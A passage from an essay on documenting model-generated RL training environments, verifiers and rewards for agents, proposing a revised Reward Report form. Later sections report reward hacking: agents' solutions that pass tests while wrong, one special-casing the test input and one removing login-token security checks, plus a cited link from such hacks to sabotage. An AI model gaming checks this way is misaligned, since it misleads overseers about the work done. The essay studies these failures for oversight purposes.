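A sensible division would make those answers public and give formulas, environments and scoring programs to regulators or auditors in confidence. On paper, the European rules for general-purpose models provide for the confidential part. Their public disclosures were designed largely for copyright holders, so anyone can look up the main websites a company scraped for training data, but only the authorities can see the description of what the model optimizes for.

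| Part of a Reward Report | Closest legal duty | Closest voluntary record | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| System details | provider, version and release date in EU documentation | system cards | dates of each reward function |
| Optimization intent | what the system optimizes for (AI Act); main parameters (Digital Services Act) | Model Spec; Claude's constitution | reward formula; oversight metrics |
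| Institutional interface | risk assessments by very large platforms | little | which roles the system takes over; a say for those affected |
| Implementation | design choices and training methods (AI Act) | examples of environments in system cards | full list of environments and rewards |
| Evaluation | test reports for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | system cards | regular measurements in use |
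| System maintenance | lifecycle changes (AI Act); change control plans (FDA) | dated Model Spec versions; risk reports | reasons for reward changes, and expected against actual results |

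## How models produce environments, tasks and rewards

None of the laws and disclosures described so far includes a full list of training environments. Writing one is at least feasible when people build every environment themselves. For *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) built 400 environments by hand to train language models to reason. Each has a program that generates problems, such as arrays to sort, and a program that checks the answers. In early trials they asked language models to build the environments, but struggled to get clear instructions, reliable problem generators and verifiers that could handle varied answers.

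Other groups leave this work to models, because building environments by hand is slow and a fixed set of tasks stops being useful once an agent has mastered it. A model may produce the tasks, the environment's responses, the scoring, or all three. Most of these systems go through similar steps, and each step produces something a developer could keep.

### From a weakness to a training environment

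Kang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, begin with an agent's failures. The agent attempts customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, taken from a benchmark named τ²-Bench. An analysis model reads the rollouts, drafts a list of capabilities, and labels each capability in each rollout as unnecessary, present or lacking. It then calculates a gap for each capability $c$:

$$\Delta(c) = \frac{\text{failed rollouts lacking } c}{\text{failed rollouts needing } c} - \frac{\text{successful rollouts lacking } c}{\text{successful rollouts needing } c}$$

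TRACE keeps a capability if the gap is at least 0.20 and at least 10% of all failed rollouts lack it. Suppose 60 of 100 failed rollouts needed a capability and 30 of those lacked it, while 50 successful rollouts needed it and 5 of those lacked it. The gap is 30/60 − 5/50 = 0.4, and 30% of all failed rollouts lack the capability, so it passes both tests. Under the paper's definition, a successful rollout cannot lack a capability its task requires, so the fraction for successful rollouts mostly measures labeling mistakes.

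In ten runs of the same analysis, the model identified three weaknesses every time and a fourth in eight of them. One weakness was acting without checking the rules. For example, a customer asked to cancel a cheap ticket, which the airline's policy prohibited. The agent canceled it because the booking software did not enforce the policy.

For each weakness, a second model writes an environment. Its prompt begins "You are an RL environment designer" and has blanks for the skill, the agent's mistake, the correct behavior and some failed rollouts. The model has to keep the benchmark's tool interfaces and create every task from a random seed, so the same seed always produces the same task. It returns a program containing invented customers and bookings, rules for how tool calls change them, and a correct solution for each task. The verifier compares the final database with that solution and checks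 that the agent gave the customer the right information.

The prompt also recommends a form for the reward:

$$r = \alpha \prod_j c_j + (1-\alpha)\sum_j w_j c_j$$

Each $c_j$ is the score for one part of the task. Suppose the parts are making the right tool call and informing the customer, with $\alpha = 0.7$ and a weight of 0.5 for each part. An agent that makes the right call but doesn't inform the customer scores 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The prompt doesn't specify $\alpha$ or the weights, so the generator's choices determine how much a missing message lowers the score.

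The generator has to run at least 100 rollouts before finishing. The targets are an average reward of 0.3 to 0.6, a standard deviation above 0.2, and differing rewards in more than 60% of the groups of attempts at the same task. These targets test whether the agent can learn from the reward, not whether the reward is correct. A verifier that gave 0 or 1 at random with equal probability would pass, with an average of 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.5, and identical scores in fewer than 1% of groups of eight. The comparison with a correct solution is supposed to prevent this, but a model also wrote that solution.

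Kang and colleagues then train a small set of additional weights for each weakness and a mechanism that chooses between them. With 5,120 rollouts, one agent's success rate on τ²-Bench rose from 32.9% to 48.2%, compared with 37.8% for training directly on the benchmark's tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, it rose from 26% to 41%. The SWE-bench result is firmer evidence because they looked for coding weaknesses in separate tasks, whereas the customer-service weaknesses came from failures on τ²-Bench itself.

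Other systems repeat the process after each round of training. *EvoMCP* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) retests the agent, chooses what it should practice next, and adapts earlier tasks to match. The instruction, the starting data and the verifier often have to change together. If a task asks for students whose quiz scores are declining, the instruction and the verifier must agree on what counts as a decline. The agent learns by imitating 2,400 successful demonstrations per round rather than by reinforcement learning, but the loop is the same. After three rounds, its success rate on one tool-use benchmark had risen from 36.9% to 53.4%. The feedback that guided each round came from the same benchmarks, so some of that gain may be specific to them.

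| Step | What a developer could keep |
|---|---|
| Choose a weakness | agent version, labeled rollouts, selection thresholds |
| Write tasks and rules | generator version, prompt and settings; the generated files |
| Produce the scoring | verifier code, or the rubric and judge model version |
| Discard broken cases | the checks, the rejected cases, the share accepted |
| Train the agent | seeds, rollouts, rewards |
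| Steer the next batch | test results and the rule for turning them into new requests |

### Environments written as code

A generator can also work from a short request instead of a diagnosed weakness. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClawEnvKit*, turn requests such as "generate 10 email management tasks, medium difficulty" into environments for assistants that use email, calendars and files. They define an environment as a triple:

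$$E = (P, M, C)$$

$P$ is the task in ordinary language. $M$ is the set of tools, along with a log of every call to them. $C$ is a list of checks $c_i$ with weights $w_i$ that add up to 1. The score for a rollout $\sigma$ with log $\mathcal{O}$ is

$$R(\sigma, E) = \sum_i w_i \, c_i(\sigma, \mathcal{O})$$

and each check returns a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose the task is to move a meeting and email the participants. The checks are the calendar entry (weight 0.3), the sent email (0.3) and the email's wording as rated by a judge model (0.4). An agent that moves the meeting and drafts an email rated 0.9, but never sends it, scores 0.3 + 0 + 0.36 = 0.66. The agent can't get credit for sending the email by claiming that it did, because that check uses the mail service's log.

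The triple doesn't contain everything that determines the reward. The grading program sets the whole score to zero if the agent takes a forbidden action. The mock services return random errors on 25% of calls, and part of the final reward depends on how well the agent recovers. The rules for how a tool call changes the data are also outside the triple, in the code of the services. To reproduce a reward, a developer therefore needs the right versions of the services and the grading program as well as $P$, $M$ and $C$.

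ClawEnvKit's acceptance filter checks that the files are well formed, that they cover everything in the request, and that the task is feasible. The feasibility check is a single call to a language model. After a failure, the system tries again up to three times and then discards the task. Li and colleagues produced 1,040 environments for $80, about 8 cents each. They used these to test agents and propose the same method for training.

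They also cap the judge model's share of the checks at 55%. A judge at that cap leaves only 45% of the weight for fixed checks, so the cap doesn't ensure that most of every score is deterministic, although they say it does.

Without good filtering, many generated environments are unusable. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) reports that only 48.6% of raw model-written web tasks could be completed within a limited number of steps. Simple rules caught structural errors but missed defects that blocked a task partway through. Agents trained on the raw environments did poorly because the environments caused many of their failures. An environment can also run without errors but score incorrectly. In one *VerifierBench* (2026) case, a model-written verifier rejected a permitted database query because the model had left the query tool off the list of allowed tools.

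Ordinary programs can multiply the number of environments further. In *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks*, Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) joined 300 environments into tens of thousands by feeding the output of one into another that accepts the same type of data. For example, a program that sorts a list can follow one that removes duplicates. They ran every combination and dropped those that crashed or timed out. Training on the combinations raised one model's average on six benchmarks from 48.2 to 51.3, compared with 48.8 for the same amount of training on the original 300. A developer could report this as 300 environments or as tens of thousands, but the smaller number is more useful if the report also gives the rules for combining them.

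An environment that a model has written as code stays the same until someone edits it. A document can identify it by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, and an investigator with the file and the seed can rebuild the exact task. Some environments are only partly fixed. In TRACE, the agent also talks to a simulated customer, and if a language model plays the customer, the same seed may lead to a different conversation.

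### Environments simulated during the rollout

Other systems have no program to save, because a neural network predicts what happens after each action. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) calls these environments "neural" and distinguishes them from "symbolic" ones, which are made of explicit rules such as code. The network's prediction may be text, pixels or a list of internal numbers.

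*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini as the environment. When the agent calls a tool, o4-mini writes a plausible response without running the tool. It works from the tool descriptions, the expected format, one sample rollout and the conversation so far. In one example, an agent looks up a customer and the simulating model makes up an email address, a street address and a date of birth. The model's settings allow random variation, so the same customer could have a different date of birth in the next rollout. At the end, o4-mini also judges whether the agent succeeded and assigns a reward of 1 or 0.

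This reinforcement learning added little on τ²-Bench, raising one model's average from 49.3 to 51.0 and another's from 40.1 to 42.8. The gain was larger on a set of office tasks, from 42.6 to 49.6. Most of the improvement had come earlier, when the models learned to imitate simulated rollouts, which by itself raised the first model from 23.8 to 49.3.

DreamGym, a system from Meta and several universities, uses a model trained specifically to simulate environments (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*). The model predicts the next state and reward from the task, the rollout so far and the most similar examples in a store of past experience. The store begins with real data and grows as the agent trains, so the same action in the same situation may get a different response later even if the simulator's weights haven't changed. To document such an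 environment, a developer would also have to save copies of the store. Agents trained only on DreamGym's output matched agents trained in real environments where both were possible. Chen and colleagues argue that training needs varied and informative experience more than perfect realism.

The largest of these simulators comes from Alibaba. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, trained it on more than 10 million records of real interactions with terminals, websites, phones and other software. At each step it predicts

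$$\hat{o}_{t+1} = f_\theta(c,\, o_{\le t},\, a_{\le t})$$

where $\hat{o}_{t+1}$ is the next observation, $o$ and $a$ are the observations and actions so far, $\theta$ is the simulator's weights and $c$ is a prompt. The prompt has five parts: the simulator's job, the available actions, the starting state, some examples, and an optional instruction about what should happen. In one case, the instruction describes a computer with 2 GB of free disk space, on which a software installation must download fully and then fail while unpacking. The developers can therefore practice rare failures on purpose. They simulated 4,000 environments this way and report larger gains than from training in real environments alone.

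Such a prompt is worth keeping because it records what the developers wanted the environment to do, though the simulator may not have done it. *EnvSimBench* (2026) lists three common simulator failures: producing a false result, giving a response that contradicts itself, and losing an earlier change, so that a deleted file reappears. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) describes a partial remedy, in which the simulator keeps the current state and the history of the rollout in files that it has to read before answering. If it has to make up details that it cannot know, it must also flag them as uncertain. Those files would help an investigator separate invented details from ones based on real software.

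Models can similarly generate environments as video instead of text. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, generates an explorable scene frame by frame from a written description and the player's movements, and keeps the scene consistent for a few minutes. SIMA 2, a DeepMind agent that plays games by looking at the screen, has practiced in such scenes while another model set tasks and estimated rewards. Because these scenes have no level file or game code, the closest equivalent a document can cite is the video of what the agent saw, together with its actions and scores.

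For any simulated environment, a document can cite the simulator's version, prompt and settings, and the saved rollouts. An investigator can read the rollouts but may be unable to find out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. If a developer rents the simulator from another company that later withdraws it, nobody can run the environment again.

### Rewards from rubrics and judgment

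A program can confirm that an agent issued a refund, but it can't easily check whether the accompanying apology was polite. To score qualities like politeness, developers use a *rubric*, a list of criteria in ordinary language, and a judge model that rates each rollout against it. A model can also write the rubric. The Qwen Team combined rubric ratings with fixed rules to train their simulator, so a judge model's ratings of realism affected the environment in which other agents later trained.

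A rubric is easy to save and read, but it doesn't fully determine the reward. A new version of the judge model may apply a stricter standard for "polite", which could change every reward even though the rubric stays the same. *VICT* (2026) instead splits a verifier into small tests. Each test has a permanent identifier and a record of where it came from, and most have a condition that a program can evaluate. The written description is only for people to read. If an agent's reward falls, a developer can see which test failed. This works well for checking whether a customer record exists, but much less well for judging politeness.

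A model can also contribute to the reward by predicting. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Agent*, describe one model as both agent and environment, although the agent acts in existing benchmarks, such as a text-based household game and a simulated shop. After each action, the agent predicts the next few states, and a program measures how closely the predictions match what happens. The reward is

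$$R_t = R_{\text{task}}\,(1 + R_{\text{pre}})$$

where $R_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary reward and $R_{\text{pre}}$ is the score for prediction. With a task reward of 1, a prediction score of 0.8 produces a total of 1.8, while a score of 0.2 produces 1.2. A failed task earns nothing however good the predictions were, which is why Wang and colleagues multiply the terms instead of adding them. But the formula still favors predictable actions when two routes to success are equally good, a preference that someone reading only the task's success criterion would miss.

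Together with a change to how often each task came up, this raised a small model's success rate from 86.7% to 90.9% in the household game and from 65.0% to 71.9% in the shop, compared with the method it builds on.

The scoring may change during training too. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that revise the reward as the agent improves. One of these systems rescores all its stored rollouts whenever the reward model changes. The same rollout can then have several scores, and a saved score is hard to interpret without knowing which version of the reward produced it.

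### Adaptive difficulty and prioritized sampling

The agent doesn't learn equally from every task it attempts. Many of these systems use a method that has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares the rewards:

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \bar r}{s}$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward for attempt $k$, $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive $A_k$ more likely and those in attempts with a negative $A_k$ less likely. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, the model has no difference in reward to learn from.

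Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *GenEnv* that when the reward is 0 or 1 and the agent succeeds with probability $p$, the strength of the learning signal is roughly proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 0.5$. The last column below assumes eight independent attempts per task.

| Success rate | $p(1-p)$ | Chance that the rewards differ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 99% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 57% |
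| 99% | 0.01 | 8% |

Suppose a generator makes equal numbers of tasks with success rates of 50% and 99%, and the training program discards every group of attempts at a task that all earn the same reward. About 93% of the remaining groups will come from the harder tasks. An accurate description of the generated tasks would report an even split, even though the agent learned almost entirely from the harder ones.

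*Adaptive difficulty* changes the tasks as the agent improves. In RLVE, each environment starts at level 0. When the agent has made enough attempts at the highest level in use and gets at least 90% of them right, the program adds the next level. It drops the lowest level once the range of levels exceeds a fixed width. In a sorting environment restricted to the two lowest levels, the share of informative problems eventually fell to zero because the agent had mastered them all. Across 256 environments, the highest levels reached after 400 training steps ranged from 0 to 12, so no single difficulty setting would have suited them all.

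Training on all 400 environments raised a model's average on six benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points in about 1,100 GPU-hours, while continuing the model's earlier training added 0.49 points in 3,600 GPU-hours. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the new environments from that of adaptive difficulty, but Zeng and colleagues also found that adaptive difficulty worked better than a fixed range of difficulty levels across the same environments.

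RLVE follows a rule that people wrote. In GenEnv, the generator itself learns to adjust the difficulty. Guo and colleagues call it an environment simulator, but it writes tasks and the means of checking them and doesn't predict responses to the agent's actions. Its own reward is

$$R_{\text{env}} = e^{-\beta(\hat p - 0.5)^2}$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of a batch of tasks that the agent solved and $\beta$ sets how quickly the reward falls on either side of one half. The agent's success rate on the generated tasks started at 13.8% and then mostly stayed between 40% and 60%, while the answers the tasks required grew about 49% longer. Its average over five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 53.6. GenEnv also did 12.3% better than a version whose generator wrote new tasks but didn't learn, which suggests that matching the difficulty to the agent helped.

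GenEnv's generator would earn close to the maximum reward for the coin-tossing verifier, because the agent would pass about half the time. The validity check confirms that a checker runs without error, but not that its results are correct. The generator also changes after every round of training, so a document that names only its first version would describe few of the tasks.

*Prioritized sampling* changes how often the agent attempts each task without changing the tasks themselves. Zong and colleagues describe systems that favor tasks on which the agent is improving fastest, old tasks that it can still learn from, or tasks on which it lags furthest behind a stronger agent. Role-Agent groups failures by cause and adds tasks with similar failures back into the training set. It found 11 kinds of failure in the household game. DreamGym combines sampling with generation by selecting tasks on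 which the agent's results vary most and writing harder versions of them.

A system that samples its environments equally can still train on an uneven mix. RLVE picks each of its 400 environments with equal probability, but then discards problems on which every attempt earned the same reward. The agent may therefore learn almost nothing from an environment that is much too hard for it, even though that environment supplies one in 400 of the problems drawn. To find out which problems the agent learned from, a developer would need a log of which problems were drawn and kept, along with the difficulty range and agent version at the time.

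## Which questions still work when a model makes the environment

Of the four sample reports by Gilbert and colleagues, only the one on MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, covers a system that learned a model of its environment. MuZero used the model to plan its moves in board games and 57 Atari games. The report contains little about this learned model. Gilbert and colleagues write that MuZero offers few tools for transparency, and that neither engineers nor outsiders can access what the model has learned. They left the questions on limitations and on how well offline tests predict real performance blank, and wrote "Not documented" under engineering tricks. The only failure they list happened to an earlier program, AlphaGo, which lost a game to Lee Sedol in 2016 after overlooking one unusual move.

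MuZero's Reward Report states, in its answer on how DeepMind evaluates the system, that for games "the simulator is reality". This is true of chess because the rules fully define the game and a program can apply them exactly. When MuZero's learned model misjudged a position, MuZero played worse, and the results of the games corrected the model. A generated environment has no outside rules to correct it. If a model writes a booking system for an imaginary airline, the verifier rewards whatever that system accepts, even if no real airline would accept it. If a neural network simulates the airline instead, any wrong prediction it makes becomes the actual outcome in the environment.

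Gilbert and colleagues did not test their form on generated environments, and nobody else seems to have published such a test. Sorting the 26 questions by how well they fit such environments therefore relies on analysis rather than experiment.

| What happens to the question | Questions |
|---|---|
| Carries over (10) | owner; contact; other resources; goal; oversight metrics; algorithm; limitations; offline results; validity; performance standards |
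| Moves up to the generator (12) | dates of the reward; performance metrics; known failure modes; reward; environment; measurement; data flow; engineering tricks; evaluation environment; reporting cadence; update triggers; changelog |
| Loses its subject (4) | roles the system takes over; stakeholders; explanations; recourse |

### Questions that carry over

Developers still have to name an owner, though more companies may be involved. In *POSEIDON*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) turned scientific code from GitHub into 97,659 training environments. They work at Tencent and a university in Guangzhou, but they used a DeepSeek model as the generator and an OpenAI model to check its work. Neither supplier decided which environments to use for training, so a report should name the team that did.

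The purpose may be easier to document than before, because developers often have to write it into the generator's prompt, as they do in TRACE. A saved copy of the completed prompt would show what the developers wanted on a given date. The copy must be exact because slightly different prompts can produce substantially different outputs from the same model. *What You Prompt is What You Get* (2026) notes this problem and proposes "prompt cards" similar to model cards. Even an exact copy records only what the developers asked for, which may differ from what the generator produced.

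The validity question becomes one of the most important on the form. Gilbert and colleagues left it blank for MuZero. This did little harm, because a public match has the same rules as a training game. But an agent that has practiced only in generated booking systems will eventually have to use a real one, so its developers must explain why they expect the practice to transfer.

### Questions that move up to the generator

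One question on the form is how the designers engineered the reward function. For a ClawEnvKit environment, the answer is that a model chose the checks and their weights, which differ in the next environment in the batch. A reader would learn little from thousands of answers like that. A description of the process that makes the rewards would be more useful, and it would have to cover the generator's version and prompt, the acceptance filter, the judge model's instructions and the sampling weights. The dates of the reward would then be the period when the developers used that combination.

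The question about the environment needs to be split into parts. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) separates the workings of a world from the task set in it. The workings are the possible states and actions, and the rule for moving from one state to the next. According to the paper, a simulator, human feedback or a language model may define this rule. The task is the reward, the starting situation, the discount factor and the horizon. In a generated environment, ordinary code may supply the workings while one model writes the tasks and another judges the results, so developers should state where each part came from.

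The acceptance filter can matter as much as the generator. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, checks and repairs raised the share of web tasks that an agent could complete from just under half to 94.8%. A report that gave only the generator and its prompt would not distinguish the original tasks from the repaired ones, even though about half of the original tasks were impossible.

*Cowork-Gym* (2026) describes a filter that could supply much of the record. The filter runs each environment, looks for leaked answers, and tests the verifier on a correct solution and on incomplete, malformed and untouched ones. It sends problems with the task back to the model that built it, and problems with the verifier back to the model that wrote it. If a problem remains after a set number of attempts, the filter rejects the environment. A count of failures at each step would show developers which model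 to correct.

The number of attempts belongs in the report too. Zhang and colleagues let their generator revise and resubmit a rejected environment for up to three rounds, which recovered 49.4% of those that had failed the first round. But each round is also another chance for a bad environment to slip through. Suppose the checking model wrongly passes a bad environment one time in ten, and the revisions fix nothing. If its mistakes are independent, the share of bad environments that get in after three rounds is

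$$1 - 0.9^3 \approx 27\%$$

Even a strict filter can only check for what its designers thought of. *EnvOS* (2026), which describes tests for environments in which agents operate computers, says that admission under its own procedure depends on the declared checks and does not prove that the environment will handle every later rollout correctly.

For measurement, developers should report how often the judge model contradicts itself. *Veritas* (2026) describes an audit of MCP-Atlas, a benchmark that uses a single judge model for all its tasks. On 72 of 500 tasks the judge changed its verdict when given the same input again, and on 47 it rejected a correct answer that was worded differently. *ProbeAgent* (2026) found no variation in 225 repeat gradings of reference solutions across 72 environments. Because these results differ so much, readers can't tell how reliable the rewards are from the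 judge model's name and instructions alone.

### People and drift

The questions about stakeholders, explanations and recourse don't apply in a training environment, because its users are simulated. The airline customer in TRACE, for example, loses nothing when the agent refuses a refund. The question about roles is still worth answering, because the generator now decides what counts as success instead of engineers.

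People affected by the deployed agent should fill the empty places. The MuZero report already does something similar with its oversight metrics, which concern human players instead of the program's own games. They track whether opponents improved and whether experts began to play differently. As an example of the first, Fan Hui, who played against AlphaGo in 2015, credited that experience with raising his world ranking from about 600th to 300th in three months.

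Developers may not know during training where the agent will work. A Reward Report covers a single deployment, while one collection of environments may train an agent that thousands of companies use. Two linked reports would handle this better than one. The training report would describe the abilities the environments teach and the kinds of people whose affairs they imitate, such as airline passengers. In one sample task from POSEIDON, an agent predicts whether a mouse virus's proteins indicate a danger to humans. The task involves no patients, but public health officials have an interest in which agents learn to do this. Each company that deploys the agent would then write its own report, identifying the actual stakeholders and the means of recourse.

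Recourse should also include a way to correct the training. If an agent wrongly refuses a passenger a refund because a faulty environment rewarded refusals, the airline can correct that decision but not its cause. The passenger's complaint has to reach someone who can find the environment and withdraw it.

Drift also has a different meaning here, because a generated environment stays the same unless someone changes the generator, the simulator or the judge model, while the real world keeps changing. If airlines change their baggage rules, the agent keeps practicing the old ones. The form should therefore have developers state which real situation an environment is meant to resemble, when they last compared the two, and what differed. Many developers would struggle to answer with a number. In their survey of environments for language-model agents, Li and colleagues find that methods for checking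 correctness are well established, but that researchers have paid too little attention to measuring the realism, variety and complexity of environments.

### From the agent to the generator and back

In GenEnv and several similar systems, the agent's results affect the environment the generator makes next, and that environment then changes the agent. It isn't obvious which of the three kinds of feedback this is.

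The shift in GenEnv resembles exogenous feedback because the agent's behavior changes the world in which it acts. But exogenous feedback lies outside the specification, and GenEnv's developers specified this shift in the generator's reward formula. They could also stop it by freezing the generator. Reporting it as drift would therefore treat their design decision as an outside event.

Behavior feedback fits better if the agent and the generator count as one system, since both learn from the agent's results. When a fixed rule adjusts the tasks, as in RLVE, this is more like control feedback, because the rule stays the same.

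Gilbert and colleagues have no category for a reward function that changes because of the scores it has given. This loop therefore belongs under behavior feedback, but the form needs an extra question about how the agent's results change its tasks and rewards. Li and colleagues' survey can help organize the answer, as it sorts systems by whether they adjust a simulator's internal parameters, adjust difficulty or add new kinds of environment.

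The loop also makes the average reward hard to interpret. GenEnv kept the agent's success rate near one half for most of training. A flat success rate could mean that the agent was improving as fast as the tasks were getting harder, that neither was changing, or that the generator had begun to reward attempts at random. Developers can tell these apart by regularly testing the agent on a fixed set of environments and never giving the results to the generator. The score on this set would be an oversight metric.

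Real exogenous feedback can still occur, but more slowly. POSEIDON draws its tasks from public code repositories. If agents trained on those tasks later write scientific code, some of it will end up in public repositories, and a later generator may turn its mistakes into reference solutions. Zhang and colleagues accept only repositories that have an accompanying paper and at least 20 stars from other users, which would slow this loop but not prevent it.

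### Thirty thousand reports

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on 30,509 tasks from 147 environments. They built most of the environments in-house, but the numbers help estimate how much work the reports would take. At one hour per report, one person could document the 147 environments in about 18 working days. The 30,509 tasks would take about 15 working years, and the full pool of 2,201,439 tasks they came from would take about 1,100 working years. An hour is optimistic, since it allows just over two minutes for each of the 26 questions.

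A model could write the reports instead. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) tested this on 48 model cards. Over half the generated cards were fully correct, and most of the errors in the others were minor. But if 40% of reports contained an error, about 12,000 out of 30,509 would be wrong, and checking every report for five minutes would take one person 15 months of full-time work. A model that misunderstood a task when it wrote the verifier might also repeat the mistake in the report.

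People could check a random sample of the tasks instead. Suppose they review 300 and find no fault. If a share $f$ of all tasks is faulty, the chance of missing every fault is $(1-f)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$(1-f)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx 0.0099$$

They could therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the 30,509 tasks are faulty, which still allows for about 300 faulty ones.

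The calculation assumes that reviewers recognize every fault they see. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had language models write wrong solutions to 49 programming tasks and ran the tasks' tests on them. Wrong solutions from one model passed the tests on 22.4% of the tasks. With a stronger model, the figure was 57.8% on the same tasks and tests. Reviewers who find faults at the weaker model's rate would catch only about 39% of those the stronger model finds. Their 300 clean tasks would be consistent with a fault rate of up to 2.6%, or about 780 faulty tasks. A report should therefore state who or what checked the tasks.

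Published fault rates are also well above 1%. Zhang and colleagues had three researchers with doctorates or similar experience review each of 600 environments from their collection, without seeing the checking model's verdicts. Of these environments, 27 failed at least one criterion or could not be conclusively verified. At that rate of 4.5%, the whole collection would contain about 4,400 such environments, all of which had passed the acceptance filter. ProbeAgent's manual check found a wrong expected answer in one of 20 environments, and either a wrong answer or an ambiguous output format in six. A sample of 20 is too small for a precise rate, but six would be unlikely if the true rate were 1%.

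### Faulty tasks that come up more often

Even an accurate fault rate can understate how much an agent learns from faulty tasks, because the training program doesn't draw every task equally often. If a share $f$ of the tasks is faulty and the program draws each of those $k$ times as often as a sound one, their share of training is

$$\frac{kf}{kf + (1-f)}$$

| Share of tasks that are faulty | Share of training if drawn equally | If drawn 5 times as often | If drawn 20 times as often |
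|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4.8% | 17% |
| 4.5% | 4.5% | 19% | 49% |

Zarov and colleagues' program first chooses an environment, favoring those where the agent's scores are changing most. Once the agent has tried every task in that environment, the program ranks the tasks by how much the rewards differed between attempts. In 95% of draws, a task's probability of being chosen is proportional to one divided by its rank. The other 5% favor tasks the program hasn't used recently. In an environment with 200 tasks, each of the top six would come up more than five times as often as the average task, and the top ten would make up nearly half the draws.

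Some faults would raise a task in this ranking. If half the attempts at a task find a shortcut and the other half don't, their rewards differ about as much as possible. A verifier that passed attempts at random would probably keep its task near the top throughout training, because the agent could never master it, while sound tasks would move down as the agent learned them. An impossible task would fall to the bottom because every attempt would fail. These conclusions follow from the ranking rule, not from measurements, but they suggest that faults that waste an agent's time are less dangerous than faults that teach it something.

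How the program chooses environments also affects how often each task comes up. The pool includes four industrial environments with 199 tasks in total, and 22 science and education environments with 1,864,593. If the program chose all environments equally often, an average industrial task would come up about 1,700 times as often as an average science and education task. But a random sample of 300 tasks from the whole pool would probably include no industrial tasks.

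Reviewers can avoid this problem by sampling from the rollouts that the agent learned from. Tasks that came up often are more likely to be in the sample, and 300 clean rollouts would show that faults made up less than about 1% of training. Reviewers would learn little about any particular environment, however. With 147 environments, they would see about two rollouts from each, and two clean rollouts are consistent with a fault rate of up to 78%.

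### Whether a report on the generator is enough

A single report on the generator might be more useful than thousands of reports on the environments it produces. A mistake in the generator's prompt may cause the same fault in hundreds of environments, and developers can correct it in one place. When an environment is a program, anyone with a question about it can read the code, which is more exact than a summary. Writing each verifier by hand does not necessarily give better results. DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, has hand-written checks for every task, but according to *Veritas*, the checks for 36 of the 106 tasks audited gave full marks to a correct solution with one piece removed.

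A document about a process can also be practical to use. *Workflow Cards* (2026) proposes short summaries of the detailed logs of computer workflows. Language models answered questions nearly twice as well when they read these cards as when they queried the underlying database. Programs could compile much of a generator's report from logs in the same way.

A report on the generator may be accurate and still miss what the agent learned from particular tasks and rewards. Rajan examined 873 successful rollouts used to train a coding agent on tasks made by planting bugs in existing software. In 19.4% of them, the agent's solution passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference solution in a case that the task described. A model reviewed these differences and judged 60 of the solutions, or 6.9% of the total, to be wrong. One made an exception for the exact input that the test used.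 Another removed security checks from a service that issues login tokens. The statement "the generator plants a bug and the tests confirm the repair" would be true of both tasks without revealing either problem.

Zarov and colleagues first found many kinds of fault by reading rollouts rather than by reviewing code. They also cite a 2025 finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues that reward hacks learned in coding environments can lead to wider misbehavior, including sabotage. If so, an average fault rate is a poor guide to harm, because a few learned hacks may affect the model's behavior elsewhere. When a neural network simulates the environment, there may be no program to inspect afterward.

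These objections are convincing, but they support keeping a record of every task, which a program can do, more than writing a full report on each. *Rollout Cards* (2026) proposes a similar record for research on agents, in which researchers would keep the complete rollouts, the rules they used to score them, and lists of anything they left out. Developers could combine such an archive with one report on the generator, and write individual reports only for tasks that came up unusually often or in which someone found a fault. Covering the ten most-used tasks in each of 147 environments would take 1,470 reports. At an hour each, that is about nine months' work for one person, which is a lot for a research group but not for a large company.

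### Entries for a revised form

Programs could fill in many entries in a revised form, but people would still have to explain the purpose, compare the environments with reality, decide who might be affected and say why they accepted a known fault rate.

| Entry | Contents | Completed by |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | model version, exact prompt, settings, source material, dates of use | program |
| Purpose | skill to teach, reason for generating environments instead of writing them | people |
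| World | code or simulator version; real situation it imitates; date and result of the last comparison | program and people |
| Reward | verifier code or judge model's version and instructions; how often repeat verdicts differ | program |
| Acceptance filter | checks, attempts allowed, shares accepted, repaired and rejected | program |
| Audit | sample size, how reviewers chose it, who or what reviewed it, faults found | people |
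| Sampling | rule for choosing tasks, discarded attempts, most-used tasks | program |
| Feedback loop | which results reach the generator, what they change, who can freeze it, scores on the fixed test set | program and people |
| Affected people | expected deployments, abilities taught, how a complaint can lead to the withdrawal of an environment | people |
| Archive | location of environment files and rollouts, and how long the developer will keep them | program |
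| Individual reports | tasks that came up unusually often or had a known fault | people |

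## Keeping a changelog while training is under way

In the imaginary traffic deployment, officials returned to their report every six weeks. But developers who train an agent on many environments at once may have to change several of them in a day, often because the agent has just found a fault. Zarov and colleagues, who give an unusually detailed account of such a run, merged 305 fixes to Avalon-M1's environments during 200 training steps.

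### Avalon-M1's audits

Zarov and colleagues checked the environments before training began. They then audited the agent's sessions every one to three days, covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions across the 147 environments in each round. A six-week interval would have spanned between 14 and 42 rounds. Each round included four kinds of check:

- *Rules for every session.* A session should have only one final result, for example, and its reward should be a finite number.
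- *Health rates.* These show how many sessions each environment lost to technical failures.
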